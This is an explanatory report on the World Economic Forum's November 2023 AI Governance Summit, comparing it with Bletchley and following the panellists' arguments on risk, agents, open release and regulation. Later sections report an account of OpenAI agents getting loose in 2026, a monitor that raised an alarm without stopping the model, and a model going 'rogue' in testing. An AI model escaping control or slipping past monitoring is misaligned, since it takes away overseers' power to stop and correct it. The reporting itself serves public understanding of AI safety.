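# The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Summit, San Francisco, November 2023

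## What was the summit, and how did it relate to Bletchley?

The AI Governance Summit was a meeting on generative artificial intelligence held in San Francisco in mid-November 2023 by the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation best known for its annual gathering of business and political leaders at Davos. More than 200 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society groups discussed how to govern a technology that most of the public had first encountered a year earlier, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Less than two weeks before the meeting, the British government had held its own AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. Many organisations attended both. The British summit ended with an agreement between governments, while the Forum issued a press release and promised to publish papers later.

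Speakers in San Francisco often referred to generative AI and foundation models. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing material and produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Most such products rest on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, on which other people can build many applications. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that he and a very good team once took about six months to build software that sends a customer's email to the right department (transcript of his panel, World Economic Forum, *AI Governance Summit 2023*, 2023). He said that hundreds of thousands of people could now build it in perhaps a week with a foundation model.

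Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, so that anyone can copy, run and change it. Sara Hooker, head of the research lab Cohere For AI, explained on the same panel that the weights are just a file, and that a lab that publishes them can no longer track where people use the model. Red teaming means having people or programs attack a model to find its failures. Hooker warned that it may mean a few friends in a chat thread to one developer, and a dedicated group that keeps testing a product already in use to another.

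Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend, but two speakers used the word differently. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, meant keeping human control over systems that may become smarter than people. Pilar Manchón, a senior director at Google, meant fitting a model to a declared set of values, which might differ between communities. A speaker could therefore call for more work on alignment without fearing a loss of control.

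### From April to November

The summit grew out of a smaller meeting in the same city. From 26 to 28 April 2023, the Forum brought over 100 technical experts and policy-makers to its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, in San Francisco's Presidio district, for a conference called "Responsible AI Leadership". Its partner was AI Commons, a non-profit organisation of AI practitioners, academics and non-governmental groups. According to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the four co-chairs were Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of LinkedIn and Amir Banifatemi of AI Commons. Jeremy Jurgens, the managing director who heads the centre, later told the November audience that the Forum had learned from the conference how little even the world's top experts understood about guiding or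 controlling the technology (World Economic Forum, transcript of the opening panel).

On 14 June the Forum published 30 recommendations from the April meeting and named them after the district. The Irish Computer Society's *WEF Publishes Recommendations on Generative AI* (2023) summarises them as asking developers to disclose where they use AI and to make generated content traceable, and as calling for more international cooperation on regulation and better public understanding. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) treats openness as an agreed good, describing open innovation and international collaboration together as "essential enablers" of responsible AI, but by November the Forum was describing openness as a matter of dispute.

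The AI Governance Alliance followed in the same month. It is the Forum's standing group of companies, governments, academics and civil society bodies. In *We must come together to ensure an AI future that works for all*, Jurgens gave it three missions, which became its working groups. "Safe systems and technologies" was to work on shared terms, benchmarks, traceability and evaluation methods. A group on applications and transformation would help leaders in business and government use generative AI well and address its biases. "Resilient governance and regulation" would work with policy-makers on ethical frameworks and on rules specific to generative AI. By January 2024 the Alliance had more than 250 members from over 200 organisations, by its own count (AI Governance Alliance, 2024).

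The November summit was this group's first large meeting. Jurgens said the Forum had never before built a summit around a single initiative, so the guests were mostly people already working with the Forum, along with outside experts and decision-makers.

### The meeting in San Francisco

On the first day the participants met in the Salesforce Tower, the headquarters of the software company Salesforce. Its president, Sabastian Niles, hosted and sat on the opening panel. The Forum released videos and transcripts of three panels. Ina Fried of the news site Axios moderated "Transformation on the Horizon", about what businesses and governments could do with generative AI. Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, led "Gen AI: New Age of Governance". Deepa Seetharaman of *The Wall Street Journal* questioned four people from research and industry in "State of Gen AI: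 Views from the Frontier".

The table lists the twelve panellists and the posts they held at the time. Its last column compares their organisations with the list of confirmed Bletchley attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Panel | Speaker | Post in November 2023 | Organisation on the Bletchley list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation on the Horizon | Gan Kim Yong | Minister for Trade and Industry, Singapore | Yes |
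| | Daphne Koller | Founder and chief executive, Insitro (drug discovery) | No |
| | Sabastian Niles | President and chief legal officer, Salesforce | Yes |
| | Jeremy Jurgens | Managing director, World Economic Forum | No |
| Gen AI: New Age of Governance | Khalfan Belhoul | Chief executive, Dubai Future Foundation | No, though the United Arab Emirates is |
| | Alexandra Reeve Givens | Chief executive, Center for Democracy and Technology (a US rights group) | Yes |
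| | Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | No, though China is |
| | David Robinson | Head of policy planning, OpenAI | Yes |
| State of Gen AI: Views from the Frontier | Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI | No |
| | Sara Hooker | Head of Cohere For AI | Yes |
| | Pilar Manchón | Senior director, Google | Yes |
| | Peter Hallinan | Leader of responsible AI, Amazon Web Services | Yes |

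The rest of the summit took place behind closed doors. In *The AI Governance Summit*, Shine and Charlton (2023), who write for the Forum, had announced sessions for each of the three working groups and discussions of AI infrastructure, national strategies, the future workforce and synthetic data (artificial data that developers use in place of real records). A participant's account, the Brookings Institution's *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023), describes two sessions beyond the recorded panels. In one, on the use of AI inside companies, participants recommended that firms set up their own AI academies, check outputs for toxic content and ensure that the model's provider keeps no customer data. In the other, on national strategies, participants discussed international standards, sector-specific rules and opportunities for emerging economies. The account does not attribute any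 of this to named speakers or record who disagreed.

Sources differ on the summit's dates. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit* (2023), the official event page, gives 13–15 November. On a later podcast from the World Economic Forum (2023), the host Robin Pomeroy spoke of a two-day summit, while Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, spoke of three days. A day of arrivals on the 13th would account for both. The panels probably took place on the 14th, although the Forum dated its transcripts of them 15 November. All three were on one morning, since Belhoul mentioned enjoying the previous session and Ng referred to something Jurgens had said "earlier this morning". The World Economic Forum's online programme lists them at 18:00, 19:00 and 20:00, which in Geneva time would be nine, ten and eleven o'clock in the morning in California. Shine and Charlton placed the frontier panel on the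 14th and the working-group sessions on the 15th. Jurgens, opening the first panel, also looked forward to "more in-depth technical discussions tomorrow", which would make little sense on the last day.

Brookings dated the summit to 16 November, which is almost certainly a mistake. *Singapore Participates in the 34th APEC Ministerial Meeting* (2023), a statement issued that day by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, already describes Gan's attendance in the past tense, and Singapore is sixteen hours ahead of San Francisco. According to the statement, Gan, a trade minister, was in the city for a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers and attended the Forum's event while he was there.

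The attendance figures are easier to reconcile. Jurgens told attendees that over 250 people had gathered. The Forum said "more than 200" before the event, and its press office repeated that figure afterwards, perhaps without a new count. Both can be true, but "more than 200" is safer to repeat because it holds under either count.

That press release, the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023), came out on 17 November with four "key takeaways". One was a call for clear definitions and a careful weighing of benefits and downsides in the release of foundation models. Two others, which overlapped almost entirely, were that poorer countries need access to data, cloud services, computing power and training, and that governments and companies must work together to provide it. The last was a call for adaptive regulation, harmonised standards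 and continued discussion of international mechanisms. None included a deadline, a sum of money or the name of anyone who had promised to act. The new element was the dispute over open release. The two takeaways on access were old, since the April meeting had already proposed resource centres where countries could share data and computing.

### San Francisco and Bletchley compared

The British government convened the Bletchley summit and the World Economic Forum, a private international organisation, convened the San Francisco one, and the guest lists differed accordingly. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of the Bletchley planners, said numbers were kept down because of the size of the venue and because the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. In the end about 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's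 *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The list of confirmed attendees has 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 entries from industry. One of the Forum's twelve panellists was a minister.

The Bletchley list does not support Pomeroy's suggestion on the podcast that the Forum stood apart by bringing regulators, companies and academics together. The list includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, Cohere For AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution, all of which also had people in San Francisco. Seven of the twelve panellists came from an organisation or government on the list. The Forum itself is not on it. The list names only organisations, so it does not show whether the same people attended both events. Different ministers took the prominent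 roles for Singapore. Gan spoke in San Francisco, and Josephine Teo, the communications minister, chaired a roundtable at Bletchley.

Teo's roundtable was about losing control of AI, the subject on which the two agendas differed most. The British summit focused on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's programme for the first day began with four roundtables on risk: misuse in biology and cybersecurity, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of human control, and harm to society through election disruption, crime or inequality. Four more then discussed what developers, national policy-makers, the international community and scientists should do. Teo's group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023),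 the group found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future systems, and it mentioned a possible pause in some parts of frontier development.

The Forum's summit covered generative AI broadly, including its uses in farming, medicine and business. Its moderators steered discussion away from more distant dangers. Fried suggested discussing fears about killer robots on a separate occasion, and Bremmer told his panel that he had "very little interest" in discussing artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match human abilities in all areas.

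Still, the two summits overlapped more than their titles suggest. Bletchley's participants also debated open release, and the roundtable on capability leaps noted that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is out. They also discussed countries that lack the means to build their own AI. The Forum gave half its takeaways to that subject, but the British meeting had more to offer, as the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

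Bletchley produced commitments from governments and AI developers, while San Francisco produced the press release and, in January 2024, a set of briefing papers from the Alliance. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. The declaration recognises that frontier AI carries serious risks and commits its signatories to study them together. The next day, a number of countries and the leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models before release. The participating countries also supported a scientific report on the state of the field, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its own testing. These political promises were not legally binding, but others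 could later hold the parties that made them to their word.

The Forum's public record shows more clearly than Bletchley's who argued what. Bletchley's roundtables were also closed, but their chairs reported back by livestream at the end of the first day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*, and the government published summaries of all eight. Those summaries cover the whole agenda but rarely identify who held which view. The Forum published nothing comparable on its working sessions, but its three panels contain well over an hour and a half of named people arguing in their own words, some of them from organisations that had just been at Bletchley. The Forum made the transcripts with speech recognition software, so their exact wording needs some care.

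The Forum presented its summit as a continuation of what governments had begun. Shine and Charlton wrote that it "follows and will build on" the Bletchley meeting, the European Union's AI Act (then still a draft law), the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7 group of rich democracies, the United Nations' new advisory body on AI, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Li gave much the same account when Pomeroy asked why the Forum had needed a second summit in one year. The claim is loosely true, since everyone in the room knew of these efforts, but the Forum's plans went back to April, and its press release mentions neither Bletchley nor the testing of models by governments. On stage, speakers discussed one product of Bletchley, the safety institute. Hooker welcomed the idea, and Givens remarked that current harms could be tackled without "big safety research institutes".

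Bletchley was the first in a series of summits. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France held the third in Paris in February 2025 as the "AI Action Summit", and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026 as the "AI Impact Summit". Geneva is next. In GZERO Media's *Can the US still lead AI innovation while cutting global ties?*, Bremmer took the change from "Safety" to "Action" in the name as a sign of the race for AI's economic benefits. In that respect, the governments' meetings have moved closer to the Forum's agenda in San Francisco.

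## Which risks did the speakers take seriously?

Most of the speakers worried about harms that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Of the twelve panellists, only David Robinson of OpenAI treated catastrophic misuse and loss of control as pressing problems, and nobody had come mainly to argue that AI might cause human extinction. When Andrew Ng dismissed existential risk near the end of the last panel, the people beside him did little to challenge his view, and the best replies to it come from people who did not speak at the summit.

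### Robinson's two worries

Ian Bremmer asked Robinson what news would alarm him most in a 2 a.m. phone call. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Robinson first named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He said models could "not yet" help someone who wanted to do something terrible, and that OpenAI had just set up a "preparedness" team to think about such dangers. His other worry was alignment, since AI was "foreseeably going to become smarter than we are". He said OpenAI had devoted 20% of its computing power to that problem.

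Robinson's answer of "not yet" held for about a year and a half. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such weapons. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), OpenAI likewise said it was treating the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and had switched on the matching safeguards. Both companies called these steps precautions, and neither had shown that a novice could build a weapon with its model. Robinson's answer may well have been right in November 2023, and he was right to plan for that to change.

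His statement about computing power has held up much less well. When OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Four months later, Robinson spoke as if the company had already set that share aside, and he didn't mention that the pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by July.

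Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have kept its promise as late as 2027, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members, and Goldman (2024) reported that it would fold their work into its wider research.

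Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike complained in public that his team had been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's real share at 1–2%. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after OpenAI's board tried and failed to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a crisis that began within days of the summit. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, Robinson's claim was wrong when he made it, though nothing suggests that he knew.

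Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. This approach put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Safety researchers kept leaving, and by August Fortune (2024) could name eight more who had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

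### Harms already happening

Alexandra Reeve Givens agreed that people needed to discuss alignment. She answered the two-in-the-morning question with a list of harms that were all "happening today", and many involved older kinds of AI as well as generative AI.

She began with economic opportunity. A hiring system trained on an employer's current staff will recommend people who resemble them, and a medical system will serve people badly if its data barely includes them. She then turned to surveillance and policing, where governments use face recognition, software that predicts where crime will occur, and people's posts and browsing habits. She ended with harm to information. Image generators may show only one kind of person when someone asks for a chief executive, and anyone can now make fake pictures of a politician at scale and spread them through accounts that look unconnected.

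One cheap remedy was for election officials to use .gov web addresses. Her organisation had surveyed American officials and found that only one in four did, which left the others easy to impersonate. Robinson thought that labelling AI-made pictures would never be enough, because some developers would not label theirs. He thought it would help more if news organisations vouched for their real photographs.

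Givens made a good case for acting at once on problems whose causes people understand. She did not claim or show that these problems were the largest. Better hiring data would not stop a biological attack, so a government that accepted her whole list would still need to address the risks on Robinson's. Robinson himself said it was essential to address both kinds of risk, and pointed to OpenAI's work on bias in its image generator.

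The other panellists mostly shared her priorities. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Jeremy Jurgens told the opening panel that fears of killer robots and disasters were "quite exaggerated" and that he was much more concerned about existing imbalances in digital safety and inclusion. Gan Kim Yong mentioned misinformation and people with ill intent. Sabastian Niles wanted bias and toxic output to "rank really high", and wanted companies to address them during product design instead of after release. Daphne Koller warned that more powerful AI is also better at picking up and amplifying errors in its data. When Bremmer asked Xue Lan directly about weapons and alignment, Xue answered with China's rules on data and algorithms, though he later said that China and the United States had a common interest in preventing an arms race in military AI.

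The moderator Ina Fried wanted to leave talk of killer robots for another occasion, but she also said that the more people recognised the possibility, the less likely it would become. None of the three recorded panels set aside time to discuss it.

### Ng's case against existential risk

Ng told the frontier panel that he had spoken to quite a few people about existential risk and "candidly, I don't get it", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He found many of their statements "vague and fluffy". He said he could not prove that AI would never wipe people out, but he also could not prove that radio waves from Earth would never attract aliens who would do the same. He called the subject a "huge distraction" from disinformation and other short-term problems, on which governments could pass rules now. He added that American officials often rolled their eyes at it, while Europe took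 it more seriously.

Ng also thought that alignment was going better than most people realised. In a recent post about his two-year-old son raiding the pantry for chocolate, he had written that he had better tools for aligning AI with human values than for aligning his son. When someone in the audience brought this up, he said he sincerely believed it. He said developers had taught ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard to be honest, helpful and harmless, and it was now very hard to get detailed instructions for a crime out of either. Because the failures attracted publicity, he thought AI was "probably already safer than most people think". He still accepted that AI could do harm and wanted heavy investment in safety.

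The comparison with aliens is unfair because the case for existential risk rests on more than bare possibility. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025) that companies are racing to build machines more intelligent than people, and that "we have no idea how to control systems more intelligent than ourselves". OpenAI had admitted the second point when it announced its Superalignment team, four months before Ng spoke. Ng could have disputed either point by arguing that such machines are very far off or that they will become easier to control as they improve. Being unable to disprove the conclusion is no reason to set it aside. People insure against fires they cannot prove will happen, and they decide how much to pay by estimating the likelihood and the damage.

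Ng's complaint about vagueness is partly fair here. Russell added that even the chief executives in the race saw a "significant probability" of human extinction. That phrase could mean almost any number, and he did not explain in his short statement how extinction would happen. Anyone who wants governments to spend money or slow an industry down should be able to give more detail.

Ng's evidence about alignment tools concerns an easier problem than the one Russell raised. A chatbot that refuses to help with a crime has learned to turn down a kind of request that its trainers foresaw. Robinson explained on his panel that, after the main training, people teach the model "what kind of an answer you think is a good answer". This works as long as people can recognise a good answer, which becomes harder when a model does work they do not fully understand. The Superalignment team was studying this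 difficulty, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one.

Ng offered no evidence that talk of extinction draws effort away from present harms, and at the summit present harms took up nearly all the time. Not all American experts in government dismiss the risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises the US government's centre for testing AI, joined the board of OpenAI's parent foundation in September 2026. He also sits on its committee overseeing safety and security across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. On joining, he warned of a serious risk that AI's acceleration would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, as quoted in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. His opinion does not settle the matter, but it is hard to dismiss as uninformed.

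### What would count as safe?

Sara Hooker also wanted to put present risks first, but for different reasons. In a World Economic Forum podcast interview recorded at the summit, she called the existential threat "less interesting" because today's models already fail in ways that need work. On the panel, she asked how anyone could measure progress in preventing extinction when there were so many possible routes to it and no good way to estimate their likelihood. She disagreed with Ng about how dangerous current products were. She saw "enormous risks" in models people were already using, including that users could not tell when a chatbot had made something up.

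Her most useful suggestion was that both camps needed better ways of auditing large models. Whether people worry about biological weapons or false answers, they must find out what a model will do across a huge range of uses. The existing methods were too loose for either purpose. Developers meant such different things by red teaming that outsiders learned very little from a company's statement that it had done some. She also objected to treating safety as a finish line, since a model can only be more or less safe.

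Hooker was right that nobody had a measure of progress on existential risk. That is a better reason to develop one than to rank the risk low, because a large danger can still be hard to measure. She classed biological and cyber threats as "perhaps more long term", but less than two years later Anthropic and OpenAI were both adding safeguards against biological misuse. They did so after testing their models, which supports what she said about auditing.

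Peter Hallinan of Amazon Web Services thought that no one could say whether a model that can do anything was "safe enough", but that the question could be answered for a use defined more narrowly than a marketing department would like. Even face recognition was too broad, because engineers tune the system differently for each use. One customer might want to watch candidates during an online exam, another to look up a found child in a database of missing children, and a third to find an actor in a video archive. A false match in the search for a child may take an official a few minutes to check, while a false alarm in an exam may lead to an accusation of cheating. Hallinan said that for uses this narrow, ordinary developers could make reasonable decisions without being "world-class philosophers and ethicists". The customer would have to do part of the testing, because the company that built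 the model cannot see the customer's private data.

This is sound advice for a business buying a tool, but it protects less against the misuse that Robinson feared. A person who wants help with a weapon will not keep to the seller's intended use, so somebody still has to test what the general model can do.

Pilar Manchón of Google asked whose values a model should follow, a question the others had mostly not addressed. She wanted different versions for different communities, and developers who would be accountable for the values they had declared. She hoped that most people shared a core set of values, but she did not say what belonged in it or who would decide. Those questions are hard because a community may want a model whose values harm a minority within it or people outside it. Her plan also depends on progress with the control problem that Robinson described, since developers would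 need a reliable way to make a model follow the values they chose.

Manchón also worried about people who cause harm because they do not understand the tools they are using. She said that if AI moved too fast for the rest of society to follow safely, there would be "a whole generation of casualties". Ng sympathised, but feared that the difficulty of doing things right was becoming "an excuse to do it wrong".

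### Agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Ng gave the example of an agent asked to do market research, which would search the web for a firm's competitors, visit their sites and write up what it found. He had seen "fantastic demos", but said that most people could not yet get agents to work for most practical commercial purposes. Narrow agents were closer to working, and some customer service bots were already starting to decide whether to issue a refund. Hooker called agents "pretty clunky" because they had to work with websites that different people had built in different ways. Hallinan said agents had already arrived, and begged the audience not to connect one to a power grid.

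Ng described the state of the technology accurately and expected it to improve. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies run large teams of them.

The speakers raised safety concerns about AI agents. Hallinan pointed out that an agent may write and run a small program in the middle of a conversation, which makes it difficult to test everything beforehand. His advice to judge safety one narrow use at a time is harder to follow with such a system. Hooker asked who would be responsible for a transaction that went wrong, and at what points a person should be able to step in. She considered this a medium-term problem that people had to start working on immediately.

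Niles looked further ahead, to agents that deal mainly with other agents in sales, purchasing or research. He said software agents on both sides had already negotiated a first confidentiality agreement while lawyers watched. People still made the decisions, but he wondered what would happen once AI was choosing where to invest capital.

Jurgens answered that finance had faced this problem before. High-frequency trading, in which programs trade with each other faster than people can, has safety mechanisms that intervene when trading gets out of control. He wanted similar mechanisms wherever agents deal with each other, and human approval that depended on the stakes. He added that an agent paying for a Netflix subscription should not need access to the whole bank account.

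It was the most practical proposal anyone made about agents, but a stock exchange sees all the trades on its own market and can halt them together, whereas agents working across the open internet have no common operator. A switch can fail even inside a single company. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI accidentally let a group of agents loose in the summer of 2026 and tightened its defences, which soon failed again. The second time, the monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before a person stopped the training run.

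That account comes from an essay David Robinson published in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, when he resigned from OpenAI. He is almost certainly the man who spoke in San Francisco. The Org's *David Robinson* lists policy planning and safety systems at OpenAI from May 2023, which fits the three and a half years he says he worked there. At the summit he had defended releasing models gradually and learning from what happened, arguing that nobody could work everything out in advance. After overseeing the safety reports for 12 major launches, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

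In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the staffer now wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He also wanted researchers to learn how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold models back when it needs to slow down. Constantin notes that the company had shelved the launch of a new model that same week because it failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

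## What rules did the speakers want for AI?

The speakers disagreed most sharply about what a law on AI should cover. Model-level regulation puts duties on whoever builds or releases a foundation model, while application-level regulation covers particular uses, such as medical devices or lending, whatever the underlying model. Andrew Ng wanted governments to regulate applications, not models. He told the frontier panel that his biggest surprise of 2023 was how much time he had spent trying to persuade governments not to outlaw open-source software.

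### Ng's case for regulating uses

Ng described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that companies were already using the same kind of model to sort email and handle legal documents, and that most of its uses had yet to be imagined. His fund had just helped a former chief executive of Tinder build Meeno, a relationship coach. A rule that slows work on the model therefore slows all of these products. He said that anyone who wants more of something should not add friction to it. He thought the world did want more intelligence, because people had become better off as they became more educated, even though some used their intelligence for bad ends.

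Ng said that a company with a billion users can afford compliance staff, while a start-up or a small research team cannot, so equal duties would let the big companies "pull the ladder up behind themselves". Open-source developers, he added, might have to stop contributing. He blamed lobbyists for the proposals and predicted "a lot of losers and a tiny number of winners". He cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had introduced reporting duties for builders of very large models, and said that some European proposals were similar. He wanted makers of medical devices to prove that their products were safe, lending software to be regulated for bias, and auditing and transparency duties to apply only to very large services.

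This works well for devices and loans. Regulators in those fields know how to recognize harm, and the same mistake by a model can be trivial in one product and fatal in another. Peter Hallinan of Amazon Web Services also wanted to judge safety one narrow use at a time, and Khalfan Belhoul of the Dubai Future Foundation said that anyone who thought they could govern AI in general was mistaken.

Ng's description of the executive order was less fair. The order's reporting duty began at 10^26 operations of training computation, and no small start-up was close to using that much. A thousand Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chips of the time, would have needed about eight years to reach the threshold, at roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each.

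His plan also doesn't cover misuse, since rules for medical devices won't apply to someone who wants help with a weapon. Harm can also come before there is a product to regulate. OpenAI's AI was still in testing when it went rogue, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). A rule that applies only when a company sells AI for a particular purpose would have taken effect too late.

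Pilar Manchón of Google said she agreed with Ng "probably 99%", but that law always lags far behind use, and judges would face millions of new uses without any precedent. This is a particular problem for application-level rules, since somebody has to notice each new use before writing a rule for it. She suggested that regulators could at least tell people where no protection existed, like a beach with no lifeguard. That would help people who choose to use a tool, but it would do less for a job applicant rejected by an employer's software, who didn't choose to use it.

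The Brookings Institution's account of the panel has the heading "Regulating application, not just tech". The words "not just" make this position more moderate than Ng's and easier to defend.

### Open release

Sara Hooker objected to treating release as a yes-or-no choice. Her lab, Cohere For AI, was about to publish Aya, a multilingual model, because most existing models served English first. Publishing the weights would help researchers and speakers of neglected languages. Developers would lose control over copies, so she wanted research into "model signatures" for tracing them, which she admitted was extremely difficult.

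The lab released Aya, which covered 101 languages, in February 2024 under a licence that allowed almost any use. Later Aya models had licences that forbade commercial use. This is the kind of middle course Hooker had in mind, though it depends on users obeying the licence. Manchón also wanted developers to decide what to release, when, and how traceable to make it. The Alliance later described five levels of access between closed and open.

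When the moderator, Deepa Seetharaman, asked Ng why he opposed extra rules if open source amplified risk, Ng replied that Hallinan had just argued the opposite. Hallinan corrected him, saying "It's both". He said that nobody can guarantee that an open image generator will watermark its pictures, but outsiders can study an open model, and what they learn improves safety for everyone.

Hallinan had the stronger argument in this exchange. Whether publishing a model does more good than harm depends on what the model can do. Publishing a translation model carries little risk and helps researchers a lot. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the harm from one bad user may outweigh the benefit from many good ones, and the developer can't take the weights back after publishing them.

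Ng also said some people in the US government would welcome a slowdown in open source, to keep the technology from adversaries. He thought a slowdown would be a mistake for America and a worse one for Europe, which would be shut out because so much of the industry was American. The government did not impose the restrictions he feared. The US Commerce Department recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models without restricting them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their release. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, some months behind the leading closed ones, so a ban on American open releases would now do little to keep AI from China. Because the lag is short, a dangerous ability may also appear in an open model soon after it appears in a closed one, with no company able to enforce safeguards.

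### The laws that followed

Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out on her panel that Biden could use only the powers of the executive branch, and that new legal duties would have to come from Congress. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Ng opposed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models that California's legislature passed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied to models based on their size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. This was essentially Ng's objection. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that also regulates models rather than their uses.

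| Rule | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results |
| EU AI Act, basic duties since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
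| EU AI Act, extra duties for "systemic risk" since August 2025 | Mainly providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents |

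SB 53 largely spares small developers, as Ng asked. A start-up that builds on someone else's model has no duties under it, and one that trains a very large model on modest revenue has only the lighter ones. But a revenue test may miss a small company that finds a cheap way to train a very capable model. The European law uses computing power as its main test, so it does less for small companies as such. It does favour open release, since providers of open models can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. It also sets rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, so governments can regulate both models and their uses.

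### Voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Cohere and Salesforce did the same in a second group in September, so most of the company speakers in San Francisco worked for signatories. Sabastian Niles of Salesforce told the opening panel that technology outpaces the law, and that companies needed voluntary guidelines as well as "strong law and sound public policy" (World Economic Forum transcript).

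Robinson said OpenAI had promised to have experts attack every major new model before release and to publish a safety report, or "system card", listing the company's worries, what it had done about them and which problems remained. The latest card, for the image generator DALL-E 3, covered the company's work on bias. He said that labs like OpenAI had expertise that governments lacked, and so had a responsibility to share it.

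Givens praised the system cards and said they should not be optional. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, she compared AI to driving. She said people feel safe at high speed because every car maker must follow the same rules and everybody understands the lanes and stoplights. One manufacturer's good practices would not be enough. She wanted laws on privacy, civil rights, transparency and compensation for people AI had unfairly harmed.

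She also found "a fundamental flaw" in how the promises came about. Companies met with governments, worked out together what the companies could pledge, and published the result without involving civil society. The pledges also had no deadlines and no outside check on progress. She offered the Global Network Initiative as a better model, in which technology companies and civil society groups work together on human rights and outsiders audit the companies. Ian Bremmer, the moderator, said that the history of social media governance did not make him hopeful.

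Events have mostly supported Givens. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Robinson's promise had covered "major" releases, and OpenAI decided which ones counted. *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Steven Adler, who used to work on testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, covers how the company's commitments to safety testing eroded. SB 53 now requires some of this reporting, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers, but it does not require an independent audit.

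### OpenAI's charity and Robinson's change of mind

Robinson gave another reason to trust OpenAI, saying it was "owned by a public charity" and had a legal duty to its mission, even if that reduced its profits. More accurately, the charity controlled OpenAI, and outside investors also held stakes with capped returns.

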